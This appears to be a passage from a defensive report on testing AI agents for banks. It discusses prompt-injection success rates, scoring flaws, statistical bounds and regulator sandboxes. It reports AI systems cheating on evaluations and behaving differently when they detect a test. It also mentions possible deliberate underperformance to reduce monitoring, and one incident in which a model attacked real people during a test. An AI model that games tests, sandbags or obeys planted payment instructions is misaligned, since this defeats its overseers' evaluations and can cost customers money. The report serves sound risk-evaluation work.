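The weights in Chen's slides for *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* are 23%, 27%, 25% and 27%, which add up to 102%, so an agent that passed every test would score 102 out of 100. In the draft, which Han and colleagues dated 5 July 2026, the weights add up to 100% in both worked examples. They are 23%, 27%, 23% and 27% for an agent called OpenClaw, and 23%, 25%, 25% and 27% for one called Hermes. Because the weights differ, the two agents' scores are not strictly comparable.

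The evaluators also used only 16 of the 55 measures for OpenClaw and 38 for Hermes. OpenClaw's score is 15.5 in the draft and 9.1 on the slides. The draft gives OpenClaw 25 points for the model itself, although it failed both measures listed there with a score of zero.

An average can hide a very low score in one area. Hermes scored 96.7 for operation and 91.7 for basic security, but only 7.4 for interaction, where it failed eight of nine measures outright, including resistance to hidden instructions. Its overall score was 57.3, just below the medium-risk band. The draft would also allow weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, which give 63.7 for the same results, so someone could get a better grade by changing the weights without fixing any of the failures.

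One serious weakness barely affects the total. With equal weights inside each dimension and OpenClaw's weights between them, an agent that passed 54 measures and scored zero on hidden instructions would get 98. The rule about defects should keep it out of the low-risk grade, but a bank that saw only the number would not know about the weakness. Requiring minimum results on the most important measures would be safer than using an average. The draft warns that users may mistake a score for proof of absolute security, and asks evaluators to publish what they tested and under what conditions.

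### Results for newer models

Models have changed quickly since these tests, and general tests suggest that some newer ones resist hidden instructions much better. *FinHarness* (2026) later used FinVault to compare safeguards around GPT-4o-mini, which is older than most of the models in the original test.

In a prompt injection test reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios where it operated a web browser. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the same 15-attempt test, and OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

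Different tests can give very different results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of hidden-instruction attacks and about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The 20.0% figure comes from a different set of attacks and allows 15 attempts. Neither the 3.77% nor the 20.0% is the probability that a bank using the model will suffer a breach.

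The same model can also perform very differently in different settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in DTap's finance tests, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A bank whose agent operates old software through a graphical interface would learn little from the coding result.

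### Simulated and real banks

A sandbox can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it would be in a bank. In FinVault, for example, the transfer tool has a setting that overrides the sanctions check. A well-designed payment system would not give the agent that setting, so the attack would fail even if the model complied. But a real bank has old systems, inconsistent records and staff who make exceptions, any of which could give an attacker a route that the sandbox lacks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their environments differ from live ones in scale, integration and operating constraints.

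A bank can narrow the gap by copying its own tools and permissions and running each attack twice, first with its controls off and then with them on. Suppose the agent obeys eight of 100 hidden instructions with the controls off, and the payment system blocks seven of those eight payments when the controls are on. The bank is relying on its controls to stop the eight payments, and it still has to fix the one that gets through. If it measured only the payments that got through, it could fail to notice that a new model obeyed 30 of the instructions instead of eight.

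### Attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed set of attacks understates the risk from a determined attacker, who can study each refusal and change the next attempt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encoding, almost never worked. The strongest adaptive method, which tried many variations and pursued the promising ones, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests. DTap adapted its attacks to GPT-5.1 and then kept them fixed, so Claude Opus 4.6's 0.6% result does not show how that model would do against an attacker who spent a week working on it.

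Even attackers who do not adapt gain from repetition. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 3.0% over 15 attempts, fairly close to the measured 2.0%, and 63% over 500 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist a similar one. Still, sending 500 emails costs a fraudster very little, so a bank needs limits on payments even with the most resistant model. Testers should also report how many attempts they allowed.

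### Tests that leak into training

Researchers publish their tests so that others can repeat them, and the code for FinVault, DTap and CNFinBench is public. A developer may later train a model on text that includes the attacks, deliberately or by accident. The model could then recognise those attacks without being any better at resisting new ones.

To measure GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI built a new test from software flaws of the previous three months, because exposure to older flaws might have affected the results of existing tests. The same problem applies to tests of how well a model resists attacks.

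A bank can write its own attacks, keep them private and compare the results with those on a public test. If an agent falls for 2% of the public attacks and 15% of private ones of similar difficulty, the public figure probably understates how vulnerable the agent is. The bank has to keep its private attacks out of any data it sends to the model's developer for training, and replace them from time to time.

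A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully, even when the attacks are new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside evidence that the model can detect evaluations. Realistic names, amounts and account histories make a sandbox harder to recognise. A bank can also compare the agent's behaviour in the sandbox with its behaviour on similar live tasks, and investigate when the agent asks for approval much more often in the sandbox.

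## How much test evidence justifies deployment

An attack success rate of 2% might be acceptable for an agent that drafts memos and far too high for one that pays suppliers. Before seeing the test results, a bank has to decide how much evidence each agent needs, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the test produced. The two most detailed proposals for finance are voluntary, and neither sets a minimum number of test runs.

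### Four tiers and their evidence packs

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) adapts model risk management, the process banks use to list, check and monitor their models. It rates an agent on its independence, its authority to act, the harm a failure would cause, its exposure to outside input and heavy use, and how easily staff could detect and reverse a mistake. These ratings, with authority and harm weighted most heavily, place the agent in one of four tiers.

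| Tier | Typical work | What the bank has to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Summaries, internal search, drafts | Read-only access; checks for errors and leaks; human review before anyone acts |
| 2. Bounded workflow | Document processing and other work with reversible actions | Tests against set pass marks; attack tests; approved tools; approval before outside effects |
| 3. High-impact | Credit decision support, compliance, messages to outsiders | Formal scores for likelihood and severity; coded rules that block forbidden steps; records that allow staff to replay a run |
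| 4. Critical autonomous | Transactions without a person | Refusal by default; separate approval and execution; an immediate stop after any violation; ways to reverse or contain harm |

An invoice agent that released payments itself would probably belong in tier 4. If a person released each payment, the bank could argue for tier 2 or 3. The paper gives no weights for the five ratings, so two banks could place the same agent in different tiers.

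Testing every new agent from scratch would be slow, so Szpruch and colleagues test capabilities that several agents can share. A capability is a component with a clearly bounded set of actions, such as retrieving documents or calculating ratios. Each capability has an evidence pack that lists the ways it can fail and links them to tests, pass marks, monitoring signals and the changes that require retesting.

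In one example, an agent drafts a memo on a company that wants a loan. It counts some earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82. The wrong figure looks plausible enough to get past a second language model, so the pack for calculations would require ordinary software to recompute each ratio. If the error occurred in live use, the bank would add it to the tests for every agent that uses the capability.

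The business team that owns the agent builds and runs the tests, and an independent risk team challenges them and approves the pass marks. Approval depends on four questions:

- Do approved capabilities, in an approved sequence, cover this use?
- Which tier does the agent belong in?
- Does it need stronger controls than earlier uses of the same capabilities?
- Are its records good enough for staff to supervise it live?

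If the answer to the first question is no, the new parts need a full evaluation. Otherwise, the existing evidence applies to the agent, and the bank tests what is different.

Reuse saves work but can make the bank overconfident. If an agent relies on four capabilities that each fail in 1% of runs, up to 4% of its runs could contain a failure, before counting mistakes in how the capabilities work together. Szpruch and colleagues require tests of the assembled agent, including under attack. They also argue that an agent has too many possible paths to test them all, so they rely heavily on controls that block forbidden steps at runtime.

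### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document that states what an agent can do reliably and the evidence for it. Hsu and colleagues circulated the paper as a working draft in September 2026. Mike Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Szpruch helped write both papers, so neither independently supports the other.

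Part of the motive is a gap in US supervision. The federal banking agencies issued new model-risk guidance in April 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI. The draft predates the OCC's November guidance for examiners.

A Profile claims that one agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. It covers the agent as the bank has configured it, including the model version, tools and credentials, so a supplier's certificate is not enough. The paper includes this example of an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime:

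| Part of the Profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Works through an alert and recommends an outcome, which an analyst has to approve |
| Setting | Retail alerts about rapid movement of money and structuring (splitting sums to avoid reports) |
| Permitted actions | Read case data, search transactions and policies, draft a narrative, recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file a report with the authorities, freeze an account, contact a customer or third party, share customer data outside the case |
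| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
| Floors | No attempt to close a case, file a report or contact a customer; no invented facts; reliable recognition of cases outside the setting; verified handling of customer data |
| Outside the claim | Trade-based laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, complex shell companies, other jurisdictions |
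| Validity | One month, or until a material change |

A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that good results elsewhere cannot offset. An agent that invents a fact in a narrative fails, however good its recommendations are.

The bank can support the claim at three levels. At Level 1, software compiles the Profile from the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent, but this step can expose a conflict, such as a policy that specifies read-only access when the agent's credential also allows changes. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the four parts of the claim has its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline level.

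Hsu and colleagues compare this ladder to the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, which also supports one form of claim with increasingly rigorous evidence. The validity period is only one month because an agent can change in a week, whereas a certified device may run the same software for years.

Some of the evidence has to come from live use. If the logs show that analysts approve nearly everything without thought, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

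The draft's examples are hypothetical and contain no test results. Nobody has yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor. The draft also leaves open how many times each test must be repeated, so an agent could meet the minimum requirement on invented facts after 20 runs or after 20,000.

### What a clean test shows

The number of runs matters because a clean test can only rule out failure rates above a certain level. Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which for large n is approximately:

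p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1% and may be far lower. But the test cannot distinguish an agent that never fails from one that would make 50 mistakes a day when handling a high volume of tasks.

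A single failure in 300 runs raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The bank would then need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%. It cannot repeat the 300-run test until the agent passes, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If staff made only cosmetic changes after each failed test and tried again, the agent would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

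An overall failure rate can also hide failures on rare kinds of work. Suppose 1% of invoices are credit notes, which reduce what the bank owes. A random sample of 300 invoices would contain about three. Even if the agent handled all three correctly, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on credit notes. Rare cases where a mistake could cost a lot need their own tests.

Testing resistance to attacks takes even more runs, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A bank whose agent has resisted 300 test attacks cannot rule out that level of risk. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 attempts to 5%, the success rate must be below about 0.05% per attempt, and showing this takes roughly 5,800 test attacks with no successes.

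### Why real tests prove less

**Repeated cases.** The formula assumes that every run is a fresh, independent example of the agent's work. If testers run 30 invoices ten times each, they have 300 runs but only 30 different invoices. With m runs of each case and a correlation ρ between them, n runs are worth about:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between runs on the same invoice, is 0.5, the 300 runs provide as much evidence as about 55 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. If the agent always treats the same invoice the same way, they provide as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the bound is about 10%. ρ can't be estimated from a test with no failures, so a cautious bank would count different cases instead of runs.

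Test results from several agents built on one model also call for caution. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the agents' risks as almost perfectly correlated and gives no credit for diversification. On that view, if 20 such agents each pass the same 300 tests, the bank does not have 6,000 independent results.

A bound on the attack success rate from a test of 300 fixed attacks applies only to more attacks of the same kind, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, describes competitions in which people develop new attacks as another source of evidence. A bank could pay testers for each new way they find to misdirect a payment, and report how many hours the testers spent looking.

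An agent can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. For example, if a checking program counts an invoice as settled when its status is "paid", and the agent can edit the status, the agent could pass without sending any money. NIST (2025) explains that such a shortcut makes the measurement invalid whether or not the model meant to break a rule, and can make a model that follows the intended rules look worse than one that does not.

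In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models tried to cheat in some of their hacking tests. The rate ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% across the models, with 475 runs each, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An agent that processes invoices may have fewer opportunities to cheat, but its testers still need to check for it.

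Reading a few transcripts is a poor way to find cheating. If three of 300 runs involve cheating and staff read 30 at random, they have a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three. CAISI uses AI models to help review transcripts, combining the scores of three reviewers. Asking the agent about its cheating is unreliable, because the models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Automated review may also get harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

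Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared six models in a test and in similar real use of Codex, its programming tool. The models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

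What the models thought the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed its purpose correctly, but 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to planted instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. The researchers matched test and real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap between the two is uncertain. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A bank could therefore use such a test to choose between two models even if the failure rates it gives are wrong.

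The error can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic has warned that a model could deliberately underperform to reduce monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

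Until developers can measure how an agent's belief that a situation is simulated affects its behaviour, a bank should not excuse a failure because the agent held that belief. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a test. In simulated repeats, the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence.

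### When old evidence expires

Test results describe the agent as it was on the day of the test. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that model risk management assumes a model stays the same until someone records a change. But an agent can change without anyone noticing. For example, if it picks its tools from a supplier's server and the supplier adds a tool, the agent gains an ability that isn't recorded in the bank's inventory.

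Hsu and colleagues would normally cancel a Profile when any of these things happens:

- the model, or the software that runs it, changes in a way that could alter the behaviour the bank tested;
- the agent moves into a new kind of work or gains a more consequential kind of action;
- someone removes a critical control;
- agents gain new ways to delegate work to each other.

Smaller changes may need only a partial retest. Szpruch and colleagues also require new tests after updates to prompts or memory, after incidents, and when behaviour drifts. Drift can matter even if no single run breaks a rule, for example if an agent gradually consults fewer sources or refers fewer doubtful cases to staff.

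Suppliers may change a model without notice, so a bank also needs to check it regularly. If the bank ran 200 varied tests every night, it would almost certainly detect a rise in the failure rate from zero to 5%. A rise to 0.1% would produce at least one failure on only about 18% of nights. The nightly check is therefore useful mainly for catching large changes, and the bank still needs to run the full test when it knows that something has changed.

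Hsu and colleagues describe a payments agent whose supplier releases a new model version. The bank suspends the agent's Profile until it has retested the agent. The agent's work may have to continue during retesting, so the contract should let the bank keep the old version for several weeks. If the bank can't keep the old version, staff can take over the work or approve each of the agent's actions.

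Large banks face this problem with many agents at once. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform. Hsu and colleagues propose a separate Profile for such platforms that sets a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. This avoids repeating the same tests for every agent, but one breach of the ceiling would void the Profiles of all the agents that depend on it.

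The computing time for a large retest may be manageable. If each run takes two minutes and 100 run at once, 30,000 runs take ten hours. Writing 30,000 different, realistic cases with known correct answers is much harder.

### Limits where evidence runs out

Some failure rates are too low for any pilot to confirm. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million payments without a failure. At 180 payments a working day, the invoice agent would need about 64 years to process that many.

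Limits on the agent can make up for some of the missing evidence, because they restrict the loss even if the estimated failure rate is wrong. Suppose the agent makes N payments a day, none larger than L, and has n clean runs behind it. The highest average daily loss from mistakes that is consistent with the upper bound is:

(3 ÷ n) × N × L

If the bank can accept $900 a day in losses and the agent makes 180 payments a day, 300 clean runs justify a cap of $500 per payment, and 3,000 clean runs justify a cap of $5,000. The agent could make 3,000 live payments in about 17 working days.

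The bank should count a live payment as clean only after staff have reconciled the accounts, because they may not notice a duplicate until the end of the month. Small payments are weak evidence about large ones, which may involve several deliveries or unusual terms. For invoices above the cap, the agent can propose a payment and staff can decide without seeing the proposal. Comparing each proposal with the staff's decision gives the bank a realistic test case without putting money at risk.

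The formula covers mistakes but not an attacker, who could behave well until the cap rises. The bank therefore still needs its total daily cap, however many clean payments the agent has made.

For the invoice agent, the decision could follow rules that the bank sets before testing:

- **Refuse** if the agent breaks a floor, for example by getting a payment to an attacker's account past the bank's controls. Staff fix the cause and begin a new test.
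- **Restrict** if the agent breaks no floor but has only 300 clean runs. It pays invoices of up to $500, and staff approve the rest.
- **Deploy** with the $5,000 cap after 3,000 clean, reconciled payments, including enough comparisons on larger invoices. A change of model returns the agent to the lower cap until the bank has retested it.

This approach works less well for rare, very large transactions. If an agent could send $50 million in one transfer, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean an average loss of up to $5,000 per transfer. The bank would need 30,000 clean runs to support even that rate. A lower cap would prevent the agent from making these transfers, so the bank should keep requiring a person to approve each one.

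## Trials run by financial regulators

Regulators in Hong Kong and the UK run programmes in which financial firms try out AI with advice from their supervisor, and Singapore is planning one for agents that handle payments. A bank with an invoice agent could learn a good deal by taking part, but a completed trial would not prove that the agent is secure, because firms do most of the testing themselves and their announced results mainly concern speed and accuracy.

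### How Hong Kong's sandbox works

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) opened its Generative A.I. Sandbox in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Only banks could apply at first. In March 2026 the city's four financial regulators (the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA) enlarged the programme and renamed it Sandbox++. Their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) lets securities firms, insurers, insurance brokers, pension trustees and issuers of prepaid cards and electronic wallets apply too.

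Each group has been larger than the last, and the projects have moved towards agents. The figures below come from HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) for the first group, an HKMA announcement (2025) for the second, and its *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* for the third.

| | First group | Second group | Sandbox++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chosen | 15 from over 40 proposals | 27 from over 60 proposals | 36 from nearly 100 proposals |
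| Participants | 10 banks, 4 technology partners | 20 banks, 14 technology partners | 30 financial institutions, 27 technology partners |
| Trials | Early 2025 to October 2025 | Early 2026 to October 2026 | Due to start in late 2026 |
| Main subjects | Chatbots, document processing, fraud detection | AI that checks other AI; agents in over 60% of uses | Agents for onboarding, payments, insurance claims and customer service |

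A regulated firm must submit the application, but a technology company can take part as its partner. The firm describes the design and the models and supplies a risk assessment. Under their terms, the regulators judge a proposal on how innovative and complex it is, how much it could contribute to the industry, and whether it would use the shared computing power fairly.

The terms also list AI-specific risk controls as "a key factor" in selection. For the second cohort, HKMA's *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025) recommended a robust safety test in every trial. When the regulators announced their Sandbox++ selections on 27 August 2026, they cited innovation, technical complexity, value to the industry and advice from a committee of academic experts, but did not mention risk controls.

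The terms give ambitious projects priority over "simpler or commonly adopted cases". An ordinary agent that pays suppliers might therefore not get in, even though many banks could end up using that kind of agent.

Trials are free, take place at Cyberport's supercomputing centre, and usually last six to eight months, including preparation and a final report. Firms may use public, anonymised or synthetic data, and the regulators encourage them to mask personal details, which protects customers. The sandbox lacks the systems that would stop a bad payment in a real bank. For example, a bank could give its invoice agent 100 invoices containing hidden instructions and count how often the agent followed them. To find out how many of the resulting payments would go through, the bank would also have to rebuild its supplier register, payment limits and approval rules inside the sandbox.

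The firm evaluates its own results, updates its regulator during the trial and submits a report at the end. In return, it gets early advice from its supervisors. The terms do not require an outside assessor, so the evidence is closest to Level 2 of the Agent Reliability Profiles, where a bank tests an agent in its own environment. The regulators state that admission to the trial does not mean they endorse the product. A firm that wants to use the product afterwards must follow its normal procedures for new technology.

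### What the first group measured

The HKMA published its account of the first group in October 2025 and told every bank's chief executive about it in a letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025). Most of the headline results are time savings. Banks cut the time needed to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30% to 80%, and the time needed to process one kind of memo from a day to about five minutes. Users rated 86% of the AI's outputs favourably.

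One bank tested whether a model could draft suspicious transaction reports, which banks send to the authorities when they suspect money laundering. The untrained model's drafts were too poor to score. Better instructions and a few examples improved their tone and structure, but the drafts scored below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the bank trained the model on 1,000 annotated narratives, its drafts scored above 0.86, and HKMA concluded that the model was a viable aid to investigators.

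BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a text matches the wording of one written by a person, so they are poor at catching factual errors. If a 200-word draft differed from the expert's version by only one digit of an account number, 199 words would still match, and the draft would score close to 1 even though its accusation was against the wrong customer. An investigator who checked the account number would catch the mistake, so the model could still save time, but a high score does not justify skipping that check.

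Another bank designed a better test, which checked a chatbot for bias. It wrote pairs of questions that were identical except for one detail, such as the customer's age or gender, and compared the answers after replacing that detail with a placeholder. It assessed more than 500 results this way. Because only that detail changed within each pair, the bank could attribute a consistent difference in the answers to it. A bank could use the same design to test how its invoice agent responds to hidden instructions, by giving the agent two copies of an invoice, one with planted text and one without, and comparing the tool calls.

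### The security tests in the first report

HKMA reports that banks wrote inputs to mislead their own models. Its examples are text with typing errors, sentences that contradict themselves ("I hate this product, but it's amazing"), and gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to find wording that misleads it. The first two are useful for checking how a chatbot handles careless or confused customers. A thief would be more likely to use the third, or to plant an instruction in a document, a method HKMA's examples don't include.

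The report does cover planted instructions as a risk, and lists five defences:

- monitoring for attacks;
- refusing questions outside the chatbot's subject;
- keeping the operator's instructions strictly apart from retrieved documents and the user's text;
- a second model that screens incoming text;
- rules that consider the purpose of a request as well as its keywords.

All five are sensible, but the list omits how many attacks the banks tried and what share succeeded. A bank therefore cannot tell what share of attacks the second model stopped or how many honest customers it blocked. Those details matter because the safety filters tested on FinVault ranged from fairly useful to worse than guessing.

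The report also recommends validating a model's output before passing it to other systems, and rejecting any output that doesn't match a fixed format. Of the report's recommendations, this is the closest to a runtime check on an agent. Such a check would stop a malformed payment request but would miss a correctly formatted request for the wrong amount.

Much of the first group's security work dealt with a different problem, models that make things up. HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) describes an "Anti-Hallucination Curriculum" that gives a model factual sources, instructs it to cite them and trains it to correct recurring errors. These steps help when the sources are sound but do little against fraud, because an agent that reads a forged invoice can quote the thief's account number accurately and cite the right page.

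The lack of attack results is easier to excuse for a chatbot or a document tool than for an agent. Most systems in the first group produced text for a person to read, so a successful attack would usually have led to a bad answer or a leak. The second group included many more systems that could take several steps on their own.

### The second group's results

The HKMA presented the second group's results on 15 October 2026. The Standard reports three of them. A risk-analysis agent cut query times by 95% "with full accuracy", a system for checking new customers' identities shortened onboarding by about 40%, and wealth-management chatbots scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance.

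A 95% cut would shorten a 20-minute query to one minute, which would benefit a risk department. The significance of "full accuracy" depends on how many queries there were and how difficult they were, and The Standard reports neither. A score above 99 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that nearly every answer was slightly imperfect or that one answer in 100 was badly wrong. Slight imperfections might not matter, but a customer who acted on a badly wrong answer could lose money.

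The second group did include attack tests. When the HKMA chose the projects, it said that several participants would use AI to simulate attacks on their own systems, mainly with deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* reports that HSBC made about 20 deepfake attempts against its detection system and that none got through.

That is encouraging, but with only 20 attempts, the system could still let through as many as 14% of such attacks. It also matters how the testers made the deepfakes. Twenty videos from one widely available program would be little evidence of how well the bank's system would stop an attacker who used a better program or studied the system first.

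Ping An Digital Bank reported an accuracy above 96% for its system for detecting manipulated or synthetic selfies. The meaning of this figure depends on the mix of genuine and fake images in the test. If 960 of 1,000 selfies were genuine, a system that accepted all 1,000 would be 96% accurate without catching a single fake. If the bank meant that its system caught 96% of the fakes, about one in 25 would get past, and the bank would also need to report how many genuine customers the system rejected. Biometric Update makes the wider criticism that too little detail about test methods is public to compare the systems or judge how they would handle attacks outside the sandbox.

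These trials tested facial recognition systems. They do not show whether an agent would follow an instruction hidden in a document, because deceiving an agent requires a different attack from deceiving a deepfake detector. A bank with an excellent detector could still have an invoice agent that follows any instruction hidden in a PDF.

Other banks announced safeguards without test figures. Bank of China (Hong Kong) completed trials of an investment-information assistant and a customer voice service, and said that all its uses have strict protections for safety, privacy and compliance, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中銀香港(02388)展示生成式人工智能第二期沙盒成果* (2026). Standard Chartered tested AI that helps staff write reports on suspicious transactions and understand customers' finances. The bank said that qualified people make the final decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】渣打歡迎「ART」框架的推出，建構安全高效的金融生態圈* (2026).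 For a report, that is a meaningful safeguard if the reviewer has time to read it. Biometric Update adds that Standard Chartered's summaries for relationship managers now take about a minute instead of several hours. A manager who relied on the summary alone could miss errors that those hours of reading might have revealed.

The HKMA published its own report on the second group on the same day. According to HK01, the report covers the group's experience and good practice in using AI to control AI risks, and is meant to help banks carry out the regulator's new guidance.

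### What Sandbox++ could add

Sandbox++ will test agents in work where a mistake can directly cost money. Its participants include the payment companies Octopus Cards and WeChat Pay Hong Kong and the insurers HSBC Life and Manulife, according to Retail Banker International. Some trials will examine whether one AI system can oversee another's actions in real time. The overseeing system would be an AI version of the checkpoint in SAFR, and nobody has published good evidence on how well such a checkpoint performs in a bank.

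To produce that evidence, a participant would need to count both the bad actions that the overseeing system misses and the good ones it stops. Suppose an insurer's agent proposes 1,000 claim payments in a trial, of which 50 are fraudulent, and the overseeing system stops 45 of the fraudulent payments and 95 of the honest ones. The insurer would learn that the system catches 90% of fraudulent payments and delays 10% of honest claimants. It could then repeat the trial, first using the same model for the agent and the overseeing system and then using different models, to compare how often the overseeing system misses fraud that the agent also missed.

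The regulators describe the sandbox as a place for "experimentation, learning, and early validation" and ask firms to keep trials exploratory and limited in time. A firm could therefore finish a successful trial without connecting its agent to live accounts. It would still need to run its own attack tests and use the agent live under tight limits before raising the agent's payment cap.

### Singapore's planned Agentic Money Sandbox

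In November 2026, Singapore announced plans for an Agentic Money Sandbox, in which companies and banks would test agents for treasury work and payments. The company would set the mandate and the bank would set the controls. There are no results yet, but this division of roles is more specific to agents than anything in Hong Kong's terms.

A hypothetical example shows why the division matters. A manufacturer tells its treasury agent to keep at least $2 million in its main account and place spare cash in deposits of up to three months. Its bank lets the agent move money only between accounts in the manufacturer's name, up to $1 million at a time, and requires a person to approve any new recipient.

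If a planted instruction leads the agent to send $800,000 to an unknown account, the bank's control stops the payment even though the amount is within the limit. If the agent misreads a forecast and puts so much into deposits that only $1.2 million remains in the main account, every transfer satisfies the bank's controls, but the agent has broken the mandate and the manufacturer may be unable to pay its staff. The bank could catch this breach only if it had the mandate in a form its systems could check.

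A useful trial would include actions that break the bank's controls, actions that break only the company's mandate, and legitimate actions. It would also have to specify what the agent should do when the two sets of limits conflict. For example, if a company authorises payments of up to $3 million but its bank allows only $1 million, the agent would need to refer any payment above $1 million to a person instead of splitting it into smaller ones.

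The sandbox could also provide the figures missing from the public accounts of SAFR's first trials. Companies and banks would each hold part of the record, so they could compare what the customer wanted with what the bank allowed, which is hard when a bank tests an agent alone.

### AI Live Testing in the UK

The FCA began AI Live Testing in October 2025 for firms that are ready, or nearly ready, to use an AI system with real customers. Firms at an earlier stage can apply to the Supercharged Sandbox, which provides computing power and data for experiments. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first firms in AI Live Testing. They worked with FCA staff and Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, on how to evaluate their systems and use them safely.

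A live trial takes place in the firm's own business, so it can reveal problems that are hard to reproduce at a site like Cyberport, such as inconsistent customer records, old software, or staff who approve everything at the end of the week. It can also show how often employees overrule the system, how often customers complain, and whether performance changes after launch.

Live use is much less suitable for testing attacks. A tester could hardly plant an instruction that made a bank's agent send a real customer's savings to a fraudster. The tester could use small sums and accounts that the bank controls, but this would exclude some of the most important attacks. A bank needs a realistic copy of its systems to test severe attacks and a limited live trial to find ordinary mistakes. AI Live Testing is designed for that kind of live trial.

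The FCA shares what it has learned with other firms mainly through its October 2026 case studies of good and poor practice, which cover more than agents. A case study can show a bank how another firm organised its monitoring, but it doesn't provide a failure rate that the bank could apply to its own agent.

### Whether these trials assess security

A security assessment of an agent should report how many attacks the testers tried, who designed them, how often they succeeded with the bank's controls on and off, and how many legitimate requests the agent refused. HSBC's deepfake test comes closest among the Hong Kong results above because its results include the number of attempts. The figures on query time, onboarding and user satisfaction show that the systems are useful, but an agent could match those figures and still send money to a thief.

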